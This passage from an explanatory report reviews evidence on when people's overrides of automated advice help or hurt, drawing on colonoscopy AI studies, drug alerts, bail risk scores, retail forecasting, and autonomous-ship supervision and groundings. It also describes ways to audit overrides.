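Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested how endoscopists perform after AI is removed. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows their detection rates beside the Polish ones. The Norwegian figures count polyps of at least 5 millimeters instead of adenomas, so only the changes along each row are comparable.

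| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegians' performance barely changed. The margin of error for the change in their odds of finding a polyp runs from a 24 percent fall to a 12 percent rise, so a lasting loss as big as the Polish estimate is unlikely. The less experienced group did better with AI and seems to have kept some of the gain, but most of what they kept disappears after adjusting for differences in their patients. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

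Pedersen and colleagues point out that both results could be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may be temporary. The Polish endoscopists may also have been missing small adenomas, which the Norwegian measure leaves out. That would also fit the steady number of advanced adenomas.

A Japanese study is closer to the Polish situation. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a hospital that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so the staff worked both with and without it for three years. In 4,712 matched procedures, detection without AI did not decline. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 endoscopists, and those with high detection rates at the start continued to improve without AI. This is probably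 the best evidence against a large, general loss of skill. But people also get better over three years of practice, which could hide a loss.

None of these studies settles Bainbridge's point about the next generation. Trainees who have always had AI drawing boxes on the screen may never develop the skill that endoscopists who learned without it can fall back on. The little evidence so far is encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who learned with AI later did better colonoscopies, although the study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists.

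The Polish figures also raise a problem for trials that compare people with and without AI. After AI was introduced, the detection rate was 25.3 percent with it and 22.4 percent without it, but the same endoscopists had a rate of 28.4 percent before they had AI. If using AI made them less careful when they worked without it, that decline would make AI look more beneficial in a trial than it was. Assigning whole clinics to have AI or not, instead of switching it on and off within each clinic, would avoid this.

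## Records of overrides in hospitals, courts and shops

Hospitals, courts and shops have recorded many thousands of overrides during ordinary work, with real patients, defendants and money at stake. Few of these records show what would have happened if the person had followed the machine. If a judge detains someone whom an algorithm recommended releasing, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have come back to court.

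Researchers can at least concentrate on the overrides, since the guided and unaided systems do the same thing whenever the person follows the machine. If a corrective override helps as much as a harmful one hurts, supervision improves results when corrective overrides outnumber harmful ones.

### Dismissed drug alerts

Prescribing software may warn a doctor that a patient is allergic to a drug or that the drug interacts badly with another. The doctor can then change the prescription or override the warning. Override rates can exceed 90 percent, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026).

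A high override rate may reflect frequent false alarms rather than carelessness. Suppose 95 of every 100 alerts are false alarms. A perfect doctor would dismiss exactly those 95. A doctor who dismissed 95 at random would, on average, dismiss 4.75 of the five genuine warnings. Both doctors have the same override rate, so we can't tell from the rate which of them is safe.

Somebody therefore has to judge individual cases. In a systematic review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) treat whether overrides are appropriate as a separate question from how often they happen. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) assess both whether the software should have displayed an alert and whether the clinician was right to dismiss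 it.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examines drug-interaction alerts at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Between 2009 and 2011, the software issued 24,849 alerts, and clinicians accepted 40 percent of them. The researchers randomly picked eight dismissals by each of the 62 clinicians who dismissed alerts most often. They judged 338 of the 496, or 68 percent, appropriate.

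That is roughly two corrective overrides for every harmful one, even among the clinicians with the highest override rates. But changing a prescription unnecessarily is often just a nuisance, whereas the 158 inappropriate dismissals put patients at risk of sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage, or serotonin syndrome, a drug reaction that can be fatal. If a harmful override does more than about 2.1 times the harm that a corrective one prevents, these clinicians would have done better to accept every alert.

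The practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts, so the share of appropriate dismissals could be higher where the software issues more false alarms. The reviewers also judged risk, and a risky drug combination doesn't harm every patient who takes it.

False alarms can also make dismissing alerts a habit, so that clinicians overlook some that could prevent harm, according to the 2026 allergy paper. The paper looks for false allergy alerts that software could identify from evidence that the patient tolerates the drug. Identifying them would do more to address false alarms than telling doctors to override less.

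### Bail judges and a risk score

A reviewer can reread a prescription but can't learn from any file whether a detained person would have committed a crime if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way to estimate this for 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city.

The judges decide whether defendants await trial in jail. By law, they may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning failure to appear in court or arrest for a new crime. An algorithm scores this risk from details such as age and criminal record, then recommends release or detention. The judges overrode its recommendation in 18 percent of 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. They detained 12 percent of the people it recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

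A strict judge who releases few people may have a low misconduct rate without being good at predicting misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

$$\Delta = M_{\text{judge}} - M_{\text{algorithm}}$$

The first term is the misconduct rate among the people the judge released. The second is the rate that would have resulted if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. A positive Δ means the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate.

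The second term is hard to measure because judges detained some of the people the algorithm would have released. The researchers estimated it as follows:

1. The judges work rotating shifts, so among people arrested at the same time and place, which judge a defendant gets is close to random. After adjusting for the shift, the researchers can treat all the judges as having similar defendants.
2. The researchers take everyone the algorithm recommends releasing, about 84.5 percent of cases. Some judges release nearly all of this group and others release fewer. The researchers plot each judge's misconduct rate within the group against the share of it that the judge released.
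3. They draw a line through these points and extend it to where a judge would release the whole group. There the line gives a misconduct rate of 13.8 percent.
4. They repeat this for other cutoffs, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

A judge who released 84.5 percent of defendants and had a misconduct rate of 16 percent would therefore be about two points worse than the algorithm.

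The researchers used the near-random assignment to estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Without it, they could only assume the best or the worst about the detained defendants, and the share could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. The judges raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The version that Angelova and colleagues published in a journal in 2025 has the same 90 percent figure.

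The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crime, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. These checks address the objection that judges may tolerate missed court dates to prevent violence.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69 percent of the judges did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people. This estimate is much less certain, with a margin of error from about 42 to 97 percent. It would mean that the judges tended to detain the wrong people. Based on the averages, about 9 percent of detained defendants would have misbehaved if released, compared with 16 percent of those the judges did release. But if the fitted line is off by one percentage point, the 9 percent figure changes by about six percentage points.

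### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. A judge's performance was not significantly linked to how often they overrode the algorithm, or to their experience, gender or political party. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

Better and worse judges responded to the defendants' scores, ages and records in much the same way, but they seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The worse judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people when an official had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental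 health, drug use and financial resources, and less to race.

The weaker judges also overreacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After a hearing for another defendant accused of committing a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed.

The two groups are not sharply separated, because the estimates for individual judges are imprecise. The "high-skill" group includes every judge with more than about a one in ten chance of outperforming the algorithm. Still, as a group, these judges lowered misconduct by 1.5 points compared with the algorithm. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second, so the differences aren't just luck. But the better judges ordered supervision and drug or alcohol conditions more often.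 If those measures reduce misconduct, some of the judges' advantage came from helping defendants rather than from predicting their behavior more accurately.

The judges also had little chance to get information the algorithm lacked. They generally decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, and hearings usually lasted less than five minutes. A judge who questioned defendants properly might add more.

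Some overrides may have more to do with blame than with risk. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for reelection followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. The judges soon returned to their usual behavior, and misconduct by defendants changed little. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. She suggests that recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions. A judge can presumably defend a release more easily if the algorithm recommended it.

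### Merchants and a stocking tool

A shop can choose at random where to follow the machine, which a court can't easily do. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports such an experiment at a chain of car-parts stores. A software tool flagged products for removal from particular stores, and merchants could decide to keep them. For each of 4,397 products, the company followed the tool in a random 15 percent of the stores and the merchants in the other 85 percent. The researchers could therefore observe the profit from both choices for the same product.

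The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent on average. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing and reduced it for mature and declining ones. The gain on growing products is the firmer finding, because the average loss was only borderline significant in some of the researchers' checks. The gain is also plausible, since past sales are a poor guide to demand for a product that has only recently started to sell, and a merchant may know why demand is about to rise.

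A later experiment had the opposite result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), merchants at a car-parts chain could change the sales forecast that went into an inventory algorithm. Their changes increased profitability by 4.92 percent compared with leaving the software alone. These merchants guided the algorithm, whereas those in the first experiment overrode its final recommendation. That may explain why they did better, but the two experiments also differed in their products and software.

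Nearly all of the gain came from a small part of the range. In their web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues attribute 97 percent of it to the fifth of products that had earned the most gross margin the year before. On some low-margin products, the merchants' changes reduced profit. Yet the merchants changed the forecasts for about 80 percent of established products, whether the margins were high or low. If they had adjusted only the top three-tenths of the range, the total gain would have been about 7 percent larger, with far fewer forecasts to review. (The researchers worked this out afterward, so another year's products might divide differently.)

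The appendix also separates the useful information in the merchants' changes from the noise. Let *ε* be the algorithm's error and *η* the merchant's change to the forecast. The variance of the final error is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon+\eta) = \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) + \mathrm{Var}(\eta) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon,\eta)$$

Any change adds the second term, which was 2,361 in the experiment. A change can reduce the variance only if it tends to offset the algorithm's error, which makes the last term negative. That term was about −4,130, so the merchants reduced the variance by roughly 1,770. A knowledgeable person can still make forecasts less accurate if their changes are too erratic.

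### Adjusting sales forecasts

Forecasting records largely avoid the problem of the missing outcome. A company knows what the software predicted, what its planners changed the prediction to, and how much it then sold. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, used more than 60,000 such records from four companies. Larger changes tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often reduced it. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones.

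The figures below come from an earlier working paper on four companies, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006). The errors are averages, as a percentage of actual sales.

| Companies | Change | Software's error | Error after the change | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three manufacturers | Upward | 29% | 40% | 34% |
| Three manufacturers | Downward | 47% | 27% | 28% |
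| One retailer | Upward | 32% | 65% | 51% |
| One retailer | Downward | 41% | 29% | 21% |

These averages make upward changes look somewhat worse than they are, because a forecast can be too high by several hundred percent but too low by at most 100 percent. For the manufacturers, the median error after an upward change fell slightly, from 20 to 18 percent, so a minority of very bad changes caused much of the harm. For the retailer, the median doubled, from 21 to 43 percent.

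Fildes and colleagues attribute much of this to optimism. A planner who hopes a promotion will succeed may raise a forecast on weak evidence, but probably needs stronger evidence, such as the loss of a customer, to cut one sharply.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies, with similar results. Planners' adjustments typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of the products, and large downward changes again did well. There was only weak evidence that planners made effective use of information the software lacked. They seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead, much as the weaker judges did. Correcting for their bias made the adjusted forecasts more accurate, so a company may not have to choose between accepting its planners' changes in full and ignoring them.

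### What useful overrides have in common

In the clearest successes, the person seems to have had relevant information that the machine lacked. But having such information isn't enough, since the weaker judges had the same kind of reports as the better ones and used them badly.

Making fewer overrides helps only if people drop the harmful ones. The car-parts merchants would have done better not to override the system on most low-margin products. In the forecasting study, the retailer changed only 8 to 14 percent of its forecasts, compared with 61 to 92 percent for the manufacturers, but the retailer's upward changes did more damage than theirs.

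Feedback could plausibly help, but there is less evidence for it. A bail judge may learn that a defendant they released committed a crime, but never that one they detained would have behaved well, so experience alone could teach a judge to be too strict. Angelova and colleagues suggest regular feedback on past defendants but didn't test it. In a 1995 laboratory experiment cited by the 2006 forecasting paper, people kept making harmful adjustments even when a display showed that the changes were costing them money. Feedback may therefore need to be combined with limits on what people can change.

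### How to audit overrides

Many organizations would forecast more accurately if they limited adjustments to their forecasts, required managers to justify them in writing and assessed the results, according to *Against your better judgment?*, which draws on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies. The same approach would suit a hospital or a shipping company. Whenever someone overrides the machine, the organization should record what the machine recommended, what the person did instead and why. The person should give the reason at the time, before the outcome can influence it.

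The auditor then draws a random sample of overrides. Sampling only the people who override most, as in the Harvard study, can show whether they are causing harm, but such a sample doesn't represent the whole staff.

The best way to establish the right answer depends on the work. For a sales forecast, the auditor can wait for the sales figures. For a drug alert, experts can review what the clinician knew at the time, preferably without knowing which choice was the machine's. Where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, the organization can follow the machine in a random share of cases, as the car-parts chain did. If cases go to supervisors at random, the method from the bail study may work, but it needs thousands of cases.

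Next, the auditor counts the corrective and harmful overrides and weights them by their consequences. Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If 60 of 100 sampled overrides are corrective, the true share is probably between about 50 and 70 percent, which is barely enough to show that corrective overrides are more common.

Judging individuals is harder still. If 68 percent of a clinician's dismissals are appropriate and an auditor checks eight of them, there is nearly a one in four chance that four or fewer will be appropriate. Audits are therefore more useful for finding bad kinds of override, such as small upward changes to a forecast, than for ranking staff.

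The auditor should also sample recommendations that people accepted. These cases show how many errors the supervisors missed, perhaps because of automation bias, and so how much supervision could improve. They don't affect whether overriding helped.

An organization can use the audit results to change the machine as well as the rules for its users. If nearly all overrides of a particular alert are corrective, the hospital should fix or remove the alert. If most overrides of another kind are harmful, the organization could require a second person to approve them, then repeat the audit to check whether that stopped the harmful ones without blocking the useful ones.

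## Ship command: simulator trials, accident reports and the rules on override

A hospital can audit thousands of overrides, but a ship's master may face only a dozen real emergencies in a career. Seafarers nevertheless have long experience of taking expert advice without giving up command, because of pilots. A pilot is a local expert who boards near a port or in a difficult channel and usually gives the steering orders there. In most waters the master stays in command, and has a duty to question doubtful orders and to take over if the pilot is about to run the ship aground. (The Panama Canal is an exception, because pilots take control of ships there.)

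That duty is hard to carry out without knowing what the pilot intends. The Nautical Institute's *Grounding of the QE2* describes how a liner with 1,003 passengers struck underwater objects while under pilotage. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the pilot, master and watchkeepers had failed to agree on a plan for the passage, and had lost track of their situation after an unplanned change of course. The master could have rejected the new course, but he had little basis for judging it. The people on the bridge also lacked information about squat, the tendency of a moving ship to sit deeper in shallow water, so a better discussion might not have prevented the grounding.

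Software that recommends a turn has roughly the same role as a pilot, except that it usually can't answer questions. A master who follows its advice is just as responsible for the result.

### A master who may be ashore

The IMO code for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS), adopted in May 2026 for cargo ships, lets the master work from a remote operations center on land. As da Luz explains in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, the master should still be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, with one responsible at a time, and each handover should give the incoming master enough time to understand the situation.

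The code also covers what a master needs to intervene. Supervisors should have ample time and information. The override should be simple, immediately available, and independent of the system it overrides. The ship's systems should keep records for at least 30 days, in enough detail for investigators to reconstruct what the software and the operators did. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier draft of the code, under which a ship that leaves the conditions its software can handle should alert the operator and enter a predefined fallback state.

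Da Luz worries most about a "capability gap," in which a master has responsibility but lacks the information, time or equipment to exercise it. For example, under the law of the sea, states must require masters to help people in danger at sea. A master on land can send an uncrewed ship to someone in the water, but that person still has to get on board. The code therefore calls for rescue equipment that works without a crew.

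Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, thinks an advanced draft of the code contradicts itself. The draft defined autonomous ships as those with systems designed and proven to operate without human help, but it also required human oversight and control. Friedman doubts that any function could be completely autonomous under such rules. She also finds it unclear whether software could run a remote operations center or whether people must.

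The contradiction seems fairly mild if "autonomous" describes what the equipment can do. An autopilot can hold a course without help even though an officer can switch it off. But there is still a practical conflict, because owners want autonomy partly to save on crew, and the savings shrink if someone must always be ready to understand and overrule each ship's software. How many ships one person can supervise is therefore an important question for the code.

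The voluntary period is meant to help answer such questions. IMO plans to start developing a binding version in 2028, adopt it by July 1, 2030, and bring it into force on January 1, 2032. The committee responsible has not yet decided how the "experience-building phase" will work. It is due to set up a working group on the phase at its next meeting, which IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026) lists for December 14 to 18.

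### Seven navigators, eight encounters

A Norwegian simulator experiment from 2024 tested whether navigators intervene when they need to, and only then. Seven deck officers each supervised an 80-meter container ship through eight encounters in a fjord. The researchers based the encounters on real traffic around a ferry crossing and chose difficult situations.

In each run, an alert called the officer to the bridge. A chart showed the original route and the system's proposed evasive maneuver, and the officer had one to two minutes before the maneuver began. Three experts had independently judged intervention necessary in four of the eight encounters and unnecessary in the other four.

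Over the 56 runs, the officers failed to intervene when they needed to exactly as often as they intervened needlessly. The scores for individual officers and encounters imply that both error rates were at least 25 percent.

The officers differed greatly in how often they intervened. One intervened in seven of the eight encounters, interrupting all four poor maneuvers but also three of the four good ones. Another intervened only twice, and so missed at least two of the poor ones. How well the officers thought they understood the system's reasoning was not clearly related to how often they were right, just as confidence did not predict skill among the people supervising robots in tunnels.

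Half the maneuvers in this experiment were poor, far more than a ship's owner would tolerate. Suppose a better system proposes a poor maneuver in one of every 20 difficult encounters, and supervisors misjudge 25 percent of the poor maneuvers and 25 percent of the good ones. In 1,000 encounters, they would stop about 38 of the 50 poor maneuvers and interrupt about 238 of the 950 good ones. Supervision would then be worthwhile only if allowing a poor maneuver did more than about six times as much harm as interrupting a good one.

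At sea that may well be true, because a collision is much worse than an unnecessary turn. Several officers who intervened needlessly also said they only wanted to make the maneuver sooner, so a button for approving it early might have prevented those interventions. But in one encounter, five of the seven officers intervened without needing to, and two of them brought the ship dangerously close to another vessel. In interviews afterward, those two were unaware of this and thought they had handled the situation adequately.

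That encounter was confusing because a ferry with the right of way had given way to a larger cruise ship. The officers did better where the traffic was simple and the reason for the maneuver was obvious. Seven people and eight encounters are too few to give reliable error rates, and the officers had never worked with such a system before. No officer steered through the encounters without the system, so the experiment can't show whether an officer with the system did better than an officer alone.

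### More ships and less time

Supervising several ships is harder than supervising one. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 people, some of them navigators and some video gamers. Each handled two simulated emergencies. In one, the software detected the problem and handed over control, while in the other the participant had to notice it and take control.

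The researchers varied five things at once:

| What varied | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Gamer or navigator | Neither group did better |
| Time spent watching beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Boredom changed, performance only slightly |
| Ships to supervise | 1 or 3 | Worse with three |
| Time to respond | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with 20 seconds |
| Software offering decision support | Present or absent | Worse without it |

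Navigational training may still be useful to a remote master, despite the result for gamers. If the groups were equal in size, each had only 16 people, and a gamer who can handle two short emergencies may still not know what to do about a fire or a distress call. The small effect of boredom is only mildly reassuring. Thirty minutes is about as long as people can watch a quiet display attentively, according to experiments Bainbridge cited, and a watch at sea commonly lasts four hours.

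Christensen and colleagues know of no published demonstration that one operator can supervise several vessels acceptably in realistic conditions. Remote centers now mostly assign one operator to each vessel. Christensen and colleagues also cite an experiment on highly automated inland vessels in which takeovers could be expected to take more than 20 seconds even in simplified situations. If so, many real takeovers would need more time than the shorter limit in Veitch and colleagues' experiment allowed.

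Masters on ordinary ships need longer still. For *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 masters about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. Such a call is a bit like one from an autonomous system, because the ship has been running without the master's involvement and the master has to work out quickly what is wrong.

The masters estimated that in an emergency they would need 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation. Nine of them said five minutes, in which a ship traveling at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles. More experienced masters didn't give shorter estimates.

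The masters recalled having an average of 8.1 minutes to act in their most stressful emergency and needing 3.1. The five-minute margin is an average, so some may have had almost no time to spare, and their memories of a stressful event may be inaccurate. A remote master wouldn't have to climb stairs to reach the controls.

A remote master, however, may have no officer to explain the problem. In the most stressful cases, 11 of 37 masters found the bridge's automatic alarms ineffective, while only one found the officer's handover ineffective. Alarms are just one source of information on today's ships, but they could be the remote master's only source at first when software hands over control of a ship with no crew aboard.

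Christensen and colleagues built a system called Semantic Lookout that might make the interval between an alert and a human takeover safer. It marks several short, pre-approved movements on a camera image, and an AI model that interprets images chooses one of them or holds the vessel in place. The operator can override it immediately with a joystick. Conventional collision-avoidance software mostly uses positions and speeds, so it may steer safely around a boat without recognizing that the boat's flag means divers are in the water.

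Across 40 harbor scenes, the AI's choices matched people's judgments more often than simple rules such as always keeping course did. In scenes with a fire, the AI's choices kept the vessel farther away. AI models that responded in under ten seconds recognized most of what slower models recognized. The researchers also tested the whole sequence on the water, from alert to human takeover, but handling one vessel in a harbor differs greatly from being a remote master responsible for several cargo ships.

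### Advice that agrees with the navigator

Navigators seem to like collision-avoidance advice most when it confirms what they already planned. Aylward, Weber and colleagues had 19 Swedish participants, including seven students, steer simulated ships with and without a program from the equipment maker Wärtsilä (*Navigators’ views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, 2022). The program suggests changes of course or speed and can "play ahead" to show how a maneuver would turn out, which participants considered its most valuable feature.

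When a suggestion matched their own plan, they described the program as a "buddy" or a co-pilot. If it disagreed with them early on, they quickly dismissed it, and some thought it might be dangerous. If it had agreed with them first, they tolerated later disagreements more readily.

Judging a program by whether its early suggestions match the navigator's plan is understandable, as it would be with a new colleague, but it could lead the navigator to reject the most useful advice. A suggestion can correct a navigator's mistake only if it differs from the navigator's plan. Early agreement may also be weak evidence of reliability, because in a simple encounter the traffic rules lead the navigator and the program to the same action.

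None of the participants had a negative attitude toward such programs beforehand, but they had good reasons for caution. The program assumes that other ships will keep their course and speed, and it accounts only for its own ship's encounters. An experienced navigator thinks about how a turn will affect everyone nearby and may guess that a ferry is about to slow down, and such considerations could justify an override. But Aylward and colleagues collected opinions and didn't score the maneuvers, so their study can't show whether the navigators were right when they disagreed with the program.

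A larger survey suggests that advice seldom changes navigators' minds. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) showed 66 current and future seafarers images of two traffic situations, then showed the same situations with a simulated assistant's decision. The typical respondent somewhat disagreed that they had changed what they intended to do after seeing the assistant.

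That doesn't necessarily show stubbornness, since the assistant was always right and most respondents had already given the expected answer, leaving little to change. To learn whether people can correct such an assistant, researchers would need to include situations in which it is wrong. Some respondents also wrote that they worried junior officers would stop learning to judge traffic themselves, much as Bainbridge feared for operators of automated plants.

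### Explaining a maneuver

Explanations could help a supervisor decide when to intervene. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) tested explanations that compare the proposed maneuver with an alternative the navigator might have expected.

Their collision-avoidance software gives each possible maneuver a total cost. The total includes separate costs for collision risk, for breaking the traffic rules, and for departing from the planned course or speed, and the software picks the maneuver with the lowest total. To explain its choice, it finds the cost on which the chosen maneuver *τ*\* improves most on the alternative *τ*′:

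$$f_{\text{explanation}} = \arg\max_f\,[f(\tau') - f(\tau^*)]$$

It then expresses that cost in terms a navigator would use. For example, if the maneuvers differ mainly in collision risk, the explanation compares how close each would bring the ship to the other vessel.

Four experienced officers watched four encounters on video and accepted or declined the maneuver the software proposed for each. They accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four refusals came in the same encounter, where two ships were approaching head-on. Those three officers wanted to contact the other ships and agree on a maneuver that would break one of the traffic rules. The software could not negotiate, so their refusals may have been a sensible use of override.

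The officers generally liked the explanations and found them most useful in complicated traffic. They also said the explanations gave them more to process. One officer ignored the explanation in a simple encounter because the planned path was clear enough. Jose and colleagues suggest providing explanations on request.

Feedback from four people can be useful for a design, but it can't show that the design improves decisions. The study also had no condition without explanations, and the officers could pause and rewind the video, which they couldn't do with a real situation at sea.

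Even in a larger trial, this method might also fail to reveal errors in the software's data about the surrounding sea, because it explains a choice using costs the software calculates from that data. The experiment assumed that the software had the exact position of every other vessel. If it had failed to detect a ship, or had the wrong position for its own, the explanation could be logical and the maneuver could still end in an accident.

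### The Royal Majesty: 17 miles off course

The cruise ship Royal Majesty had such a position error in June 1995. It was traveling from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board when it ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The ship left Bermuda at noon on June 9. According to NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), half an hour later the navigator compared the ship's GPS position with its position from Loran-C, a separate system that used radio stations on land. The two positions were within about a mile of each other. Shortly afterward the GPS receiver stopped getting satellite signals. Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn (2003), who analyzed the accident from NTSB's report, note that the receiver's antenna had separated from its cable.

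The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's course and speed. It gave a brief alarm and displayed small letters to indicate the change, but nobody noticed. Dead reckoning can't detect wind and current pushing a ship sideways, so the autopilot kept the estimated position on the planned track while the ship drifted west. The error grew by only about half a mile an hour, too slowly to be obvious at any one moment.

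The officers had several chances to discover the problem on the second day.

| Time on June 10 | Evidence available | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 17:00 and 18:00 | Loran-C position | The chief officer later testified that he compared it with GPS and found a difference of about a mile |
| 18:45 to 19:20 | Radar target about where he expected the first buoy | Glare kept him from seeing it, but he took it for the buoy and told the master they had passed it |
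| From about 20:30 | A yellow light, then several high red lights, on the side toward Nantucket | The second officer acknowledged the lookouts' reports but took no action, and nobody told the master |
| 21:45 | No sighting of the second buoy | The second officer told the master he had seen it |
| Shortly before 22:20 | Blue and white water ahead | The second officer kept to the course |
| 22:20 to 22:25 | The ship swerved sharply | The second officer took manual control, and the master saw Nantucket on a second radar and ordered a hard turn, too late |

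The chief officer's testimony about Loran-C is hard to reconcile with the final error. If the ship drifted at a steady rate, it was already about 14 miles off course by 17:00, and a working Loran-C receiver should have shown most of that error. He may have misremembered the comparison or made it carelessly.

The officers could easily have switched to manual steering at any time, and they had nearly two hours between the first strange light and the grounding. But they had no reason to take control while they believed the ship was on course, so the failure was in monitoring and diagnosis.

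The master was paying attention. He repeatedly visited the bridge or telephoned, and he asked the officers five times about the buoys. He also checked the ship's progress on the paper chart and the radar's map display. But the officers had plotted the chart positions from GPS, which the map display also used. The two agreed because they shared the same error. This is the double-counting that Amin and colleagues modeled, with an overlap close to 100 percent.

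Asking about the buoys was a much better check because a buoy's location doesn't depend on the ship's receiver. But the officers let GPS influence their answers. The chief officer identified the radar target largely because it appeared when and where he expected it from the GPS position, and he didn't tell the master that he hadn't seen the buoy by eye. The second officer hadn't seen the other buoy at all. He later explained that GPS showed the ship on its track and that the radar might have failed to detect the buoy.

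The ship would presumably have gone aground in much the same place with nobody on the bridge, so the officers didn't make the automated system perform worse, but they failed to correct it. The NTSB blamed their overreliance on automation and the second officer's failure to act on the warnings, along with the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge equipment, and the procedures for using it. Sharing the blame this way seems fairer than blaming the officers alone, since better equipment would have made a lost satellite signal hard to miss.

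### HMNZS Manawanui: an autopilot nobody switched off

On October 5, 2024, HMNZS Manawanui, a New Zealand navy survey ship, was surveying a reef off the southern coast of Samoa when it failed to respond to attempts to change direction. The crew realized that something was wrong, but the ship continued toward land and ran aground. All 75 people on board got off. The ship caught fire and sank the next day.

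In interim findings that the navy released in November 2024, a court of inquiry concluded that the crew had tried to override the autopilot without turning it off, the one step needed to gain control. They believed they were steering by hand and mistook the lack of response for a failure of the thrusters, the propulsion units that also steer the ship.

The crew could see that the ship wasn't turning, and a bridge panel showed that the autopilot was engaged. They could have regained control by disengaging it at any time before the ship reached the reef. The procedure for a suspected thruster failure included checking that the ship was under manual control, so following it would have revealed the real problem.

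A wrong diagnosis is particularly hard to correct when the evidence seems to confirm it. If you think the thrusters have failed, each command that has no effect makes you more certain. Extra supervisors did not help. The navy opened a disciplinary process covering the officer controlling the ship, the officer supervising them, and the commanding officer. The inquiry's full report, published in 2025, also found serious weaknesses in training, planning and risk assessment.

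The Royal Majesty's crew had working controls but didn't know they needed them, so better information about the ship's position would have prevented that accident. It would not have prevented the Manawanui accident, because that crew knew they had to turn but didn't know why their controls weren't working. A more useful remedy there might be an autopilot that disengages when somebody moves the steering controls firmly, just as pressing the brake cancels cruise control in most cars.

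That design also lets somebody disengage the autopilot by accident. In 1972 an airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades after its autopilot stopped holding altitude, probably because a pilot had bumped the control column, and the crew noticed too late. A ship whose autopilot disengages this easily therefore needs a conspicuous signal when it does.

The new code's provision for a simple and immediate override addresses the Manawanui's problem fairly directly. But the code covers only cargo ships, so it would not have applied to the navy ship or the cruise ship.

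### The overrides nobody investigates

Accident investigators see mostly the cases in which officers failed to correct an automated system, so these two accidents don't show how often officers succeed. Suppose that ships' position systems fail silently on 1,000 voyages, and that officers notice in time on 990 of them. The other ten ships run aground. All ten accident reports will describe officers who trusted the system too much, even though officers caught 99 percent of the failures.

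If officers caught only half the failures, there would be 500 such reports instead of ten, and all of them would still describe officers who trusted the system too much. The proportion of accidents that involve overreliance therefore doesn't show how often officers rely on a system too much. Researchers also need to know the total number of failures, and nobody counts the ones that officers fixed without reporting them.

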